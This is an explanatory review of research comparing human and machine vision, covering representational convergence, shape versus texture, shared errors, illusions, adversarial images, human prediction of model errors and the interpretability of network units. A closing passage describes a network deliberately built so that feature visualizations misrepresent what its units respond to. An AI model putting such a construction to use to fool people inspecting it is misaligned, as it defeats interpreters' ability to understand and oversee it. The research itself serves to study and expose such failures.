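If models built and trained in different ways ended up with the same dimensions, those dimensions would probably reflect the world more than any particular design, and people live in the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that models become more alike internally as they grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, because they all model one reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a more fundamental reality. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) summarises one kind of evidence for the hypothesis, which is that pictures that a vision model encodes similarly have captions that a language model also encodes similarly.

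*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines the directions in a model's representations that most increase its tendency to produce each word. The arrangement of these directions in a language model mostly matches the arrangement in a vision model once one of them is rotated. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so the two arrangements have roughly the same shape. The researchers took a word's direction from a model that had only processed text, rotated it, and added it to some of the image patches inside a vision-language model. This changed which object the model named in that part of the picture, which is hard to explain without some real correspondence between the two models.

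In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) studied what vision models have in common. They broke down the similarity structure of 162 models into 50 dimensions each, or 8,100 in total. For every pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one and measured how well the matched dimensions agreed. A dimension's universality score was its average agreement across all the other models, corrected for chance. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means every model has the same dimension.

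The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed only to 0.84, so 0.54 is fairly high, though still short of full agreement. Online raters then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared, 80% were at least partly semantic. Model size, accuracy and the amount of training data did not explain how much a model shared with the others. Models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across models.

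These findings support the convergence hypothesis and are encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand these systems in human terms. But Mahner and colleagues also measured how much each dimension mattered by removing it and checking how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarity structure. Within a typical model, the correlation between a dimension's importance and its universality was only 0.08, so the dimensions that people could not name mattered about as much as those they could. Someone who understood every shared dimension would still miss much of how the model sorts pictures.

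The shared dimensions were also only slightly better at predicting people's choices. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

The first study by Mahner's group described all of a network's dimensions and found that networks lean towards the visual. The second found that models converge on the conceptual, but it found meaning mainly in the dimensions that many models share, so the two results need not conflict. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* similarly suggests that different languages and kinds of data share the most abstract levels of representation but differ at levels closer to the surface.

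Critics question what supporters infer from convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of language models arrange the same inputs. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design, and training made these models less similar.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers shared knowledge from a single similarity score. It is less of a problem for the study of 162 models, which included different designs and found no statistically significant effect of design on universality. But Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models are suited to tasks people find useful, so the models' agreement might partly reflect what people photograph and name. For someone who wants to judge a model by their own perception, the size of the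 overlap matters more than its origin, and so far the overlap is partial.

### Training a model to sort as people do

Training can make vision models sort images more as people do. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) first adjusted one large vision model until its measures of similarity between images matched human odd-one-out choices. They used this "teacher" model to pick the odd one out in about ten million sets of three new photographs, far more than people could have judged. They then trained several other vision models to reproduce the teacher's choices, including how uncertain it was.

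To test the results, they collected new human choices about three kinds of triplet. Some triplets mixed broadly different things, some stayed within one category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people and how well people agreed with each other.

| Triplet | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
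| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the weakest model classified photographs well but was close to guessing on broad comparisons. Its representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After the training, they were closer to those of other animals. The models could exceed the human figure because they only had to match the majority, which individual people often don't. The general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models had before the training, or slightly better. Their ability to discuss pictures fluently was evidently not enough to make them sort pictures as people do.

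Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the models to imitate human choices, so better agreement with those choices would be expected whatever the process behind it, and doesn't prove that the models now see like people. Two other results are more informative because the training did not aim at them. In 32 of 40 tests, the models got better at recognising a category from a single example. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. Some of the structure in human choices therefore seems to be useful for recognition itself.

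### Right answers for the wrong reason

Researchers can compare the mistakes people and models make, as well as how they sort pictures. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained the network ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among stray line segments. People seem to do this by following the line as a whole. They got 88% right in a version of the task with two pictures to choose from, and the network got 99.95%.

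The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, which suggests it had not learned what a closed shape is. People still managed 91% with white lines instead of black.

Funke and colleagues then trained a second network that could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow an outline around. It still reached almost 90%. It used a short line segment with a loose end as a sign of an open outline, which worked because all the stray segments in the training pictures were longer. A person would probably not think of this. ResNet-50, the first network, apparently didn't rely on this clue either, since it did well on pictures in which the clue was misleading. The experiment showed that the task could be solved without following the outline, but not how ResNet-50 had solved it.

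### Texture and shape

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by the shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). This is the best-known difference between human and machine vision, and it became a popular summary of how networks see.

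The view that vision models rely mainly on texture is now out of date as a general description. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to read from recent models' activations how they separate an object from its background, then replaced the textures with random ones. In several models the probes worked just as well, so shape was enough. Training with language also seems to make models rely more on shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image encoders still relied mainly on texture, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

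Part of the disagreement is about the test itself. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture around an object raises models' shape scores, even though the object's shape stays the same. The score therefore cannot be measuring shape perception alone. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the conflicting pictures do not reveal a clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP. Using its own measure, the paper finds that sensitivity to both shape and texture contributes to these models' accuracy.

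The answer depends on the model. An older or narrowly trained network may well mistake the cat for an elephant, while a recent one can use the outline. But a model that uses shape does not necessarily use it as a person does, and *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* calls for direct comparisons with people before anyone concludes that it does.

### Failing on the same pictures

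A measure called error consistency shows how far two observers fail on the same pictures. Take again a person and a model who each get 90 out of 100 right. By chance alone, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would match on 82%. Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most there could be:

(observed agreement − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)

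If they fail on the same ten pictures, the result is 1. If each fails on a different ten, they match on 80% of pictures and the result is about −0.11. A second measure, misclassification agreement, is how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied both measures to pictures that earlier researchers had blurred, faded, covered with noise or distorted in other ways. Amounts of blur and noise are not directly comparable, so they grouped the conditions by how much each one reduced human accuracy. They left out the most extreme group, where people could only guess.

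On mildly difficult pictures, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were typically more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear pictures. Convolutional networks are an older design that builds up from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while vision transformers let distant patches exchange information from the start. On very difficult pictures, the transformers' errors were about as human-like as those of vision-language models, and both were more human-like than those of convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise.

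Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. One person's misreading of a distorted picture predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's. Some distortions did lead people and models to the same wrong answer. The human baseline is not very precise because only four people saw each condition, and the study tested established models such as CLIP and BLIP, not the large assistants people talk to today.

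### Illusions: seen or remembered

Visual illusions are mistakes that nearly everybody makes, so they are an attractive test of whether vision models misjudge images as people do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equally long lines looks longer because of the direction of the arrowheads at its ends. *Illusions in Humans and AI*, a survey by Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports that networks trained only to recognise objects in ordinary photographs sometimes respond to brightness and size illusions much as people do. Similar demands may lead people and networks to develop similar shortcuts.

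Even when a vision model misjudges an image as people do, the cause may differ. Funke and colleagues discuss a network that reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which coiled patterns in a still picture seem to turn. In people, the effect requires small eye movements or blinks, and the network had neither.

Vision-language models raise a further problem because their training data probably included text about the famous illusions. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues therefore tested models on classic illusions and on altered versions in which the usual answer was wrong. They also removed the misleading surroundings, such as arrowheads, to check whether a model could make the comparison without them. A model got credit only if it answered both a question and its reverse correctly.

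OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 98% on the original size illusions but 2% on the altered versions. It scored 60% on the altered versions when the misleading surroundings were removed, so it could often detect the difference in size. It seems to have recognised the illusion and given the textbook answer, that the two things are equal. A person seeing the illusion for the first time would have said that their sizes differ.

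The researchers then told the models to ignore what they knew and judge only by what was visible. GPT-5's score on the altered pictures rose to 66%, but its score on the originals fell to 14%. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch between recalling and looking. Under the same instruction, GPT-5 was still right every time about equal shapes without the misleading surroundings, so the surroundings changed its judgement, as they do a person's in an illusion. But the scores do not show whether GPT-5 took the same line to be longer as people do, or whether its two answers agreed. It may have a human-like illusion that its memory usually hides, or the extra marks may confuse it.

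The small model GPT-5-nano probably tended to answer "not equal" regardless of the picture. It scored only 19% on the originals, but also only 26% when equal shapes appeared with nothing around them. Without the plain comparisons, the 19% could look like the effect of a strong illusion.

These models date from 2025. People also recall answers. A psychology student who knows the Müller-Lyer figure will say that the lines are equal, but still sees one as longer and can report both facts.

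### Pictures that people find easy

Some of the largest differences appear in tasks people do without much thought. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to count the loops in a tangle of rope, follow a winding path or find every copy of an irregular shape. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. The best model without tools, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

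People solve such tasks by looking back at the picture repeatedly, whereas these models receive it as a fixed set of image tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can still draw on different tokens as it works through a problem, but the models did not do so reliably. Most went wrong within the first step or two when listing what lay along a path, and when counting, they missed a larger share of the items as the number of items grew. Letting a model write its own image-processing programs raised the best score to 50.6%. One program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor in a maze, and the model accepted the result although the overlay it had just drawn showed the error.

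Newer models do better on some of this. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. With three attempts per question, GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of those about tracing lines, compared with 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 65.6% of all the questions but only 27.5% of those about counting, which was still the best counting result of any model. The researchers had removed questions that models already found easy, so these figures are not everyday error rates. They do show that a model's weaknesses can change a good deal from one version to the next, so an intuition about them that was right last year may be wrong now.

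*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the kinds of inferences people make from a scene, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. The researchers had excluded questions that a close-up of the picture would answer, yet they traced 53% of the failures to things that were visible, such as size or the direction someone was facing. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of them failed for the same one of eleven causes. Models may therefore resemble one another more than they resemble people in how they fail, as well as in how they sort pictures.

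Some of the models' mistakes resemble human ones. One picture in *HumanSightBench* has a speech bubble with the made-up word "cirto", and all four of the models in the example read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout". People also read past misspellings when they know what to expect. In another picture, 106 rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one. When asked to count them, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three attempts, and the other models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. A person could easily lose count of that many rings, although the three people who checked the question, and who were allowed to zoom in, all got it right. Su and colleagues caution that such examples do not establish what caused the errors.

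## Whether people can predict what a vision model will see

People and vision models only partly agree in how they sort and misjudge pictures, but people might still be able to predict what a model will make of a particular picture. A person can foresee a mistake that they would never make themselves, as when a teacher who has never confused "their" and "there" can often tell which pupils will. Psychologists have tested this by showing people a picture and asking them what a network called it. Many of these tests use adversarial images, which are designed to make a network go wrong.

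### Two kinds of adversarial image

The best-known kind is a slightly altered photograph. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. An image classifier takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel, each between 0 and 255, and gives a probability to each category it has learned. A small change to one value changes these probabilities slightly. An attacker can calculate which changes would raise the probability of a chosen wrong category, make them, and repeat. To keep the picture looking the same, the attacker limits how far any value may move to *ε*. With *ε* = 2, a value of 120 has to stay between 118 and 122. Each change is small, but a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values to adjust. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed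 and Mozer, 2024) gives the example of a vase of flowers that a network labels a cat after such changes, though to a person it is still obviously a vase.

The other kind is a meaningless pattern. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced patterns that a network confidently assigned to familiar categories. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies pictures at random and keeps the ones that score best. Some of the patterns contain regular shapes, such as the crossed red lines that the network labelled "baseball". Others look like television static and got labels such as "robin" and "centipede". Nguyen and colleagues described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

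### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested that description in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told online participants about a machine that can name what is in a picture but sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. Zhou and Firestone call this a "machine-theory-of-mind" task, after the psychologists' term for working out what others believe and want.

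In the first experiment, people saw 48 of the more regular patterns. For each one, they chose between the network's label and the label of another pattern. They picked the network's label 74% of the time and preferred it for 45 of the 48 patterns.

Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder by replacing the random label with the network's second choice, so people had to decide whether the network had called a golden blob a bagel or a pretzel. They also offered all 48 labels at once and asked a separate group to say what each picture was. Four more experiments used images resembling television static, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with misleading surface textures, one of which can make a network label an orange as a power drill.

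The table gives two summaries of the results. The first is the share of participants who beat chance, from Zhou and Firestone's paper. The second is how often the average participant chose the network's label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) calculated this from the same data.

| Task | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
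|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
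| Photographs with noise in a corner: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Solid objects: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a "surprisingly reliable guide" to how machines classify and misclassify pictures.

In the two experiments with 48 labels, people who tried to think like a machine agreed with the network about as often as people who just said what they saw (averages of 10.1% and 10.0%). This suggests that the participants had no separate idea of how the machine worked. They probably chose the label that they thought the pattern most resembled and assumed that the machine would choose it too. This argument from their own case predicted the network's choices better than chance.

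### How 90% and 10% can both be right

"About 90% of people beat chance" and "average agreement was 10%" describe the same answers, but the first suggests that people understand the network well and the second that they hardly understand it.

With 48 patterns and 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the network on one pattern on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with at least two matches as beating chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. A person with two matches counted as much as a person with 48. If every participant had matched the network on exactly five patterns, 100% of them would have beaten chance, but average agreement would have been 5/48, or about 10%.

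Dujmović and colleagues also worked out how a group of blindfolded participants would do:

- The probability of no matches is (47/48)⁴⁸, or 36.4%.
- The probability of exactly one match is 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)⁴⁷, or 37.2%.
- That leaves 26.4% with two or more matches.
- Adding half of the 37.2% gives 45%.

The figures of 88% and 90% should therefore be compared with 45%. They show beyond reasonable doubt that people found something in the patterns, but none of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched the network on even half of the patterns. The average is the better guide to how well people can predict how a network will label a particular picture, and on average they were wrong nine times out of ten.

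Some patterns were much easier than others. The one that the network labelled a chain-link fence looks like one, and the "computer keyboard" has rows of rectangles. When people guessed the network's answer from 48 labels, the correct label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance, but it was the most popular choice for only 25%.

### Labels that fit equally well

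Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by superficial features such as colour. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. One pattern has a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled it a volcano. If the other three labels are random, "volcano" may well be the only one that fits the curve. Participants given random alternatives chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Another group got alternatives that shared the pattern's visible features, which for the volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". They chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The network had chosen its label with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 categories, including the competing ones.

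The next experiment changed the patterns instead of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues had made five patterns for each category, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like it. New participants then agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that looked most like their category, and below chance on those that looked least like it. The network was equally confident about both. If it had learned what a penguin looks like in roughly the way people do, every pattern it labelled "penguin" should have looked at least a little like one.

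People did no better than chance on static that Dujmović and colleagues generated themselves, and did not reliably agree with the network on any picture. The researchers also tried 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. With competing labels, people chose the networks' answer less often than they would have by guessing. So people may not expect a label even when different networks agree on it.

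Firestone was one of the reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal eLife published the exchange alongside it. In the review of an earlier draft, Firestone compares the dispute to one about a diet. Someone could refute the claim that a diet is totally ineffective by showing either that dieters lost 10% of their weight on average or that 95% of them lost some weight, even though the second result doesn't show how much they lost. Zhou and Firestone wanted to refute the claim that the patterns were totally unrecognisable, and both ways of summarising their data do that. According to Firestone, Nguyen has since agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

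Firestone also thought it unfair to focus on the task with 48 labels, which was meant to be demanding. People often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read all the options. And Dujmović and colleagues had picked the competing labels by eye, so other people were likely to find them tempting too. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the original paper had gone well beyond refuting Nguyen. It had called people's agreement with the machine "surprisingly universal" and argued that the agreement went deeper than superficial features.

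Firestone is right about the narrow claim, since even 28.5% was reliably above chance. But the objection to the competing labels is less convincing for prediction. All of those labels were also available to the network, which assigned them almost no probability. Someone predicting how a model will misread a picture doesn't usually have a short list with only one plausible answer.

### Changes too small to notice

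Zhou and Firestone did not expect people to decipher every adversarial image. In a famous example, tiny changes all over a photograph of a panda make a network label it a gibbon, and they doubted that anybody could see a gibbon in it. They attributed this to the limits of human eyesight, which may not detect such small changes. Dujmović and colleagues answer that acuity can't be the main explanation for the difference between people and networks, because some attacks only change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle, and people can easily see those changes.

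Tiny changes do have some effect on people, though. Elsayed, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) found that altered pictures could push people towards the network's mistake when shown only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. For example, they might alter a photograph of an omelette once towards "cat" and once towards "truck", then show both versions side by side. Participants said which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others.

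Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, report that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary. Yet with *ε* = 2, they chose the version the alteration predicted on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. The bias was statistically reliable across 389 participants and increased with larger alterations. People's choices also depended on which category the question named, so they can't just have been picking the more distorted picture. A network not used to make the alterations chose the predicted version on 85.3% of trials.

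Human vision and these networks therefore seem to share a sensitivity to some very faint patterns, although the patterns affect the networks far more strongly. People don't know they have this sensitivity, so it does little to help them predict what a network will see. Someone who feels they are guessing when they choose between two pictures of omelettes can't tell by looking that a network will call one of them a cat.

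### Photographs nobody has altered

Networks also misclassify ordinary photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unmodified pictures that reliably cause such errors. The network DenseNet-121 classified only about 2% of them correctly.

*When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) used pictures of this kind, such as a bird whose shadow makes it resemble a sundial and a straw beach umbrella that resembles a broom. In five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify and what the wrong labels would be. They could still do it when the pictures appeared one at a time in a continuous stream. Nartker and colleagues suggest that ordinary people can sense how hard a natural image is to classify. Noticing what an object resembles should help more with these pictures than it does with static.

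Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) report less favourable results in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They asked 160 people to predict which of two labels the network ResNet-50 had given to each of 89 photographs. If the network had been wrong, the options were its answer and the correct one. For example, it had labelled one accordion a vacuum cleaner and another a breastplate. If it had been right, the options were the correct label and the category it most easily confused with that label.

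Some participants also saw heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network. Others saw four example photographs, two for each label, and a further group saw both. Folke and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives the log-odds *x* of a correct prediction. The probability is then 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). For a natural adversarial photograph without any explanation, *x* was −1.06, which is a probability of 26%. The same formula gives the other figures in this table, which are for a typical participant and category.

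| Photographs | No explanation | Heat maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, network wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Standard, network wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Standard, network right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

When the network made a mistake, people who saw no explanations predicted its answer correctly much less than half the time. They could see that the picture showed an accordion and expected the network to see one too. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nartker and colleagues. Asking people which photographs a machine will get wrong tells them that it makes mistakes, whereas Folke's participants had to consider that possibility themselves, with the correct answer in front of them.

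Heat maps raised people's accuracy on the adversarial photographs by 23 percentage points and lowered it by only two or three points on those the network got right, so they evidently helped people tell the two cases apart. Folke and colleagues think this is because the maps show when the network has relied on something strange. The examples raised accuracy on the network's mistakes by nine or ten points at most and lowered it by about nine on its correct answers, so they may only have made people more suspicious in general. Folke and colleagues say that, on adversarial photographs, heat maps helped about four times as much as examples did, but their fitted model implies a little over twice as much.

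Even with a heat map, people predicted the network's mistakes no more accurately than a coin toss. The explanations also contained information that would not be available before the network had run, because the researchers had selected the examples so that a simulated learner would arrive at the network's actual answer. Such explanations might help someone catch an error afterwards, but the experiment provides less evidence about whether they would help anyone foresee one.

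Other studies of heat maps report similarly limited benefits. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people shown heat maps predicted the network's behaviour correctly only 60.7% of the time. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) lists an earlier experiment by Folke's group in which heat maps again helped people with incorrect classifications but hindered them with correct ones.

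### Learning a model's habits

The tests most like a conversation with a modern vision-language model involve an older system that answers questions about pictures. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) nicknamed it Vicki in *It Takes Two to Tango*. Vicki picks each answer from a fixed list of 1,000 and must answer even if the question makes no sense for the picture.

In the first test, 88 people who knew only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images predicted whether it would get particular questions right. They expected it to succeed 75.5% of the time, but it succeeded 61.5% of the time. Their predictions were correct 59.9% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always predicting success. These figures imply that they foresaw about 79% of Vicki's correct answers but only 30% of its mistakes. They were often optimistic about counting, one of Vicki's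 weak points.

Practice made people much better at predicting Vicki's answers. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people predicted Vicki's answers to one question about 50 pictures and saw its actual answer after each prediction. They then predicted its exact answer for 50 new pictures without feedback and were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for people who had never had feedback. Always guessing Vicki's most common answer to the question would have been right 31.4% of the time, which is better than people did without practice.

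People mostly learned the model's habits. It nearly always said that it was not raining, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime". It based its counts of people on the general layout of the scene. Someone who only considered how they would answer the question themselves would not have thought of any of this.

Heat maps and displays of Vicki's confidence made no significant difference to people's predictions. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations. However, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that explanations helped people anticipate a different system's wrong answers.

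Showing people groups of pictures to which Vicki had given the same answer was also a poor way to teach them to predict Vicki's answers. They guessed the shared answer 68.7% of the time during training but scored only 41.6% on single pictures afterwards, well below the people who had practised on single pictures.

A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people had to predict what a vision-language model would say about a picture, so there seem to be few if any tests like these with current models. The older results may not apply to them, because the models have changed so much. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that recent models describe pictures about as well as the best human describers, and gives the example of a flashlight that an earlier model missed and Gemini detected. A model that writes free text also doesn't have to choose the nearest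 of 1,000 labels, so it could call the golden blob "an abstract yellow swirl" instead of a bagel.

As models improve, it becomes safer to assume that they see what people see, at least in everyday photographs. But people who made much the same assumption about Vicki missed most of its mistakes, and current models still fail at counting and line-tracing tasks that people find easy. Practice might help people predict those failures too. In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found informally that what people had learned about one question-answering model carried over to another, but successive models may now differ too much for this to work.

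## Reading human meaning into a network's internal features

A heat map concerns only one answer about one picture. To learn what the parts of the network do in general, interpretability researchers measure how its units respond to many pictures, but a person still has to decide what the responses mean.

### How a unit gets its name

The simplest method is to label a unit from its top-activating examples. A researcher runs many photographs through the network and looks at the few that produced the strongest responses in the unit. If they all show dogs' faces, the researcher calls the unit a dog-face detector.

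The trouble with photographs is that things occur together. Dogs' eyes nearly always come with dogs' faces, so much the same photographs would come top whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Feature visualization, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, aims to separate the two by creating an image that contains only what drives the unit:

1. Start with an image *x* of random noise and compute the unit's activation, *a(x)*.
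2. Calculate the gradient ∇*a(x)*, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Change the image by a small step in that direction, *x* ← *x* + *η*∇*a(x)*, where *η* is a small number.
4. Repeat until the unit responds strongly.

The calculation is much like the one behind adversarial photographs. On its own, it tends to produce patterns that mean nothing to a person, so researchers shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, which favours patterns that activate the unit in more than one position. The results can look remarkably like feathers or dogs' snouts, but it is hard to tell from the image how much of this resemblance is due to the unit and how much to the shifting and rotating.

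The researcher also has to choose which images to look at. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that a visualization depends on the starting noise and on exactly what the procedure maximises. Three runs on a single unit produced what look like cats' heads, the fronts of cars and bees' bodies. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly show only the extreme end of its range. The label "animal" fitted one dimension of VGG-16 on its top photographs, but not on many of the others.

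Freiesleben thinks that confirmation bias then affects how people name units, because they look for concepts they already have and easily find them in strange, ambiguous images. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that an image with wing-like elements may also contain small shapes that people ignore. If the unit mainly responds to those shapes, "wing" is the wrong name, but people won't think of the right one because they haven't noticed the shapes.

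### From "responds to" to "represents"

A unit that reliably responds to wings might not help the network recognise birds. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part has to become active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part has to remove or alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. Visualisations and the inputs that activate a unit most strongly provide evidence only for the first condition.

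Freiesleben applies these conditions to network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. People mark where a concept appears in a picture, and the researchers compare that region with the region where a unit in the network responds most. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose each region covers 100 squares of a grid. If they share eight squares, the score is 8/192, or just over 4%, which was enough to count the unit as a detector for the concept. The best examples Freiesleben found scored 30%, or about 46 shared squares. In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors for "airplane".

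A follow-up study removed units and found that accuracy on the relevant class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts. But if 37 units all help to recognise aeroplanes, removing one should do little harm. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also make little difference, but infers this from the small average effect. If the units do work together, calling any one of them "the aeroplane unit" would at least be misleading.

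### Whether the pictures help people predict

A person who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict how covering part of a picture will affect the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using units from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They made two copies of each photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each copy with a plain square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

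Each of five groups had 50 online participants. People who saw no images of what the unit responds to were right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those who saw nine feature visualizations were right 67% of the time, and those who saw nine photographs that strongly activate the unit did about equally well. Mixing the two kinds of image, or blurring all but the most important part of each photograph, made no real difference. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

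Choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. These rules did not depend on the unit at all, and people who saw the visualizations scored only about four percentage points higher. Those people also agreed with one another relatively little, which suggests that they read different things into the same images. Some units, such as one that apparently responded to yellow and black, were much easier than others. The square was also crude, since it could not cover exactly the shape that mattered.

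*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret, as they might be if their extra units let them give each feature its own. The study compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. They saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then decided which of two new photographs activated it more.

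When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Visualizations helped less. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old, and networks that made more human-like decisions were no easier to interpret. The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph was among those that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. Performance fell sharply with less extreme photographs. The names people give units may therefore describe only the units' strongest responses.

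These experiments are now old. Their largest network had about a fifth as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B's vision encoder alone, and researchers have since developed other ways to describe units. But researchers still tend to name a unit after the examples that activate it most strongly.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. They started with a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier *E* to give 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. With a large constant *k*, and with ReLU meaning that negative numbers become zero, the circuit amounts to this:

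- *B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)
- *C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))
- *A* = *B* + *C*

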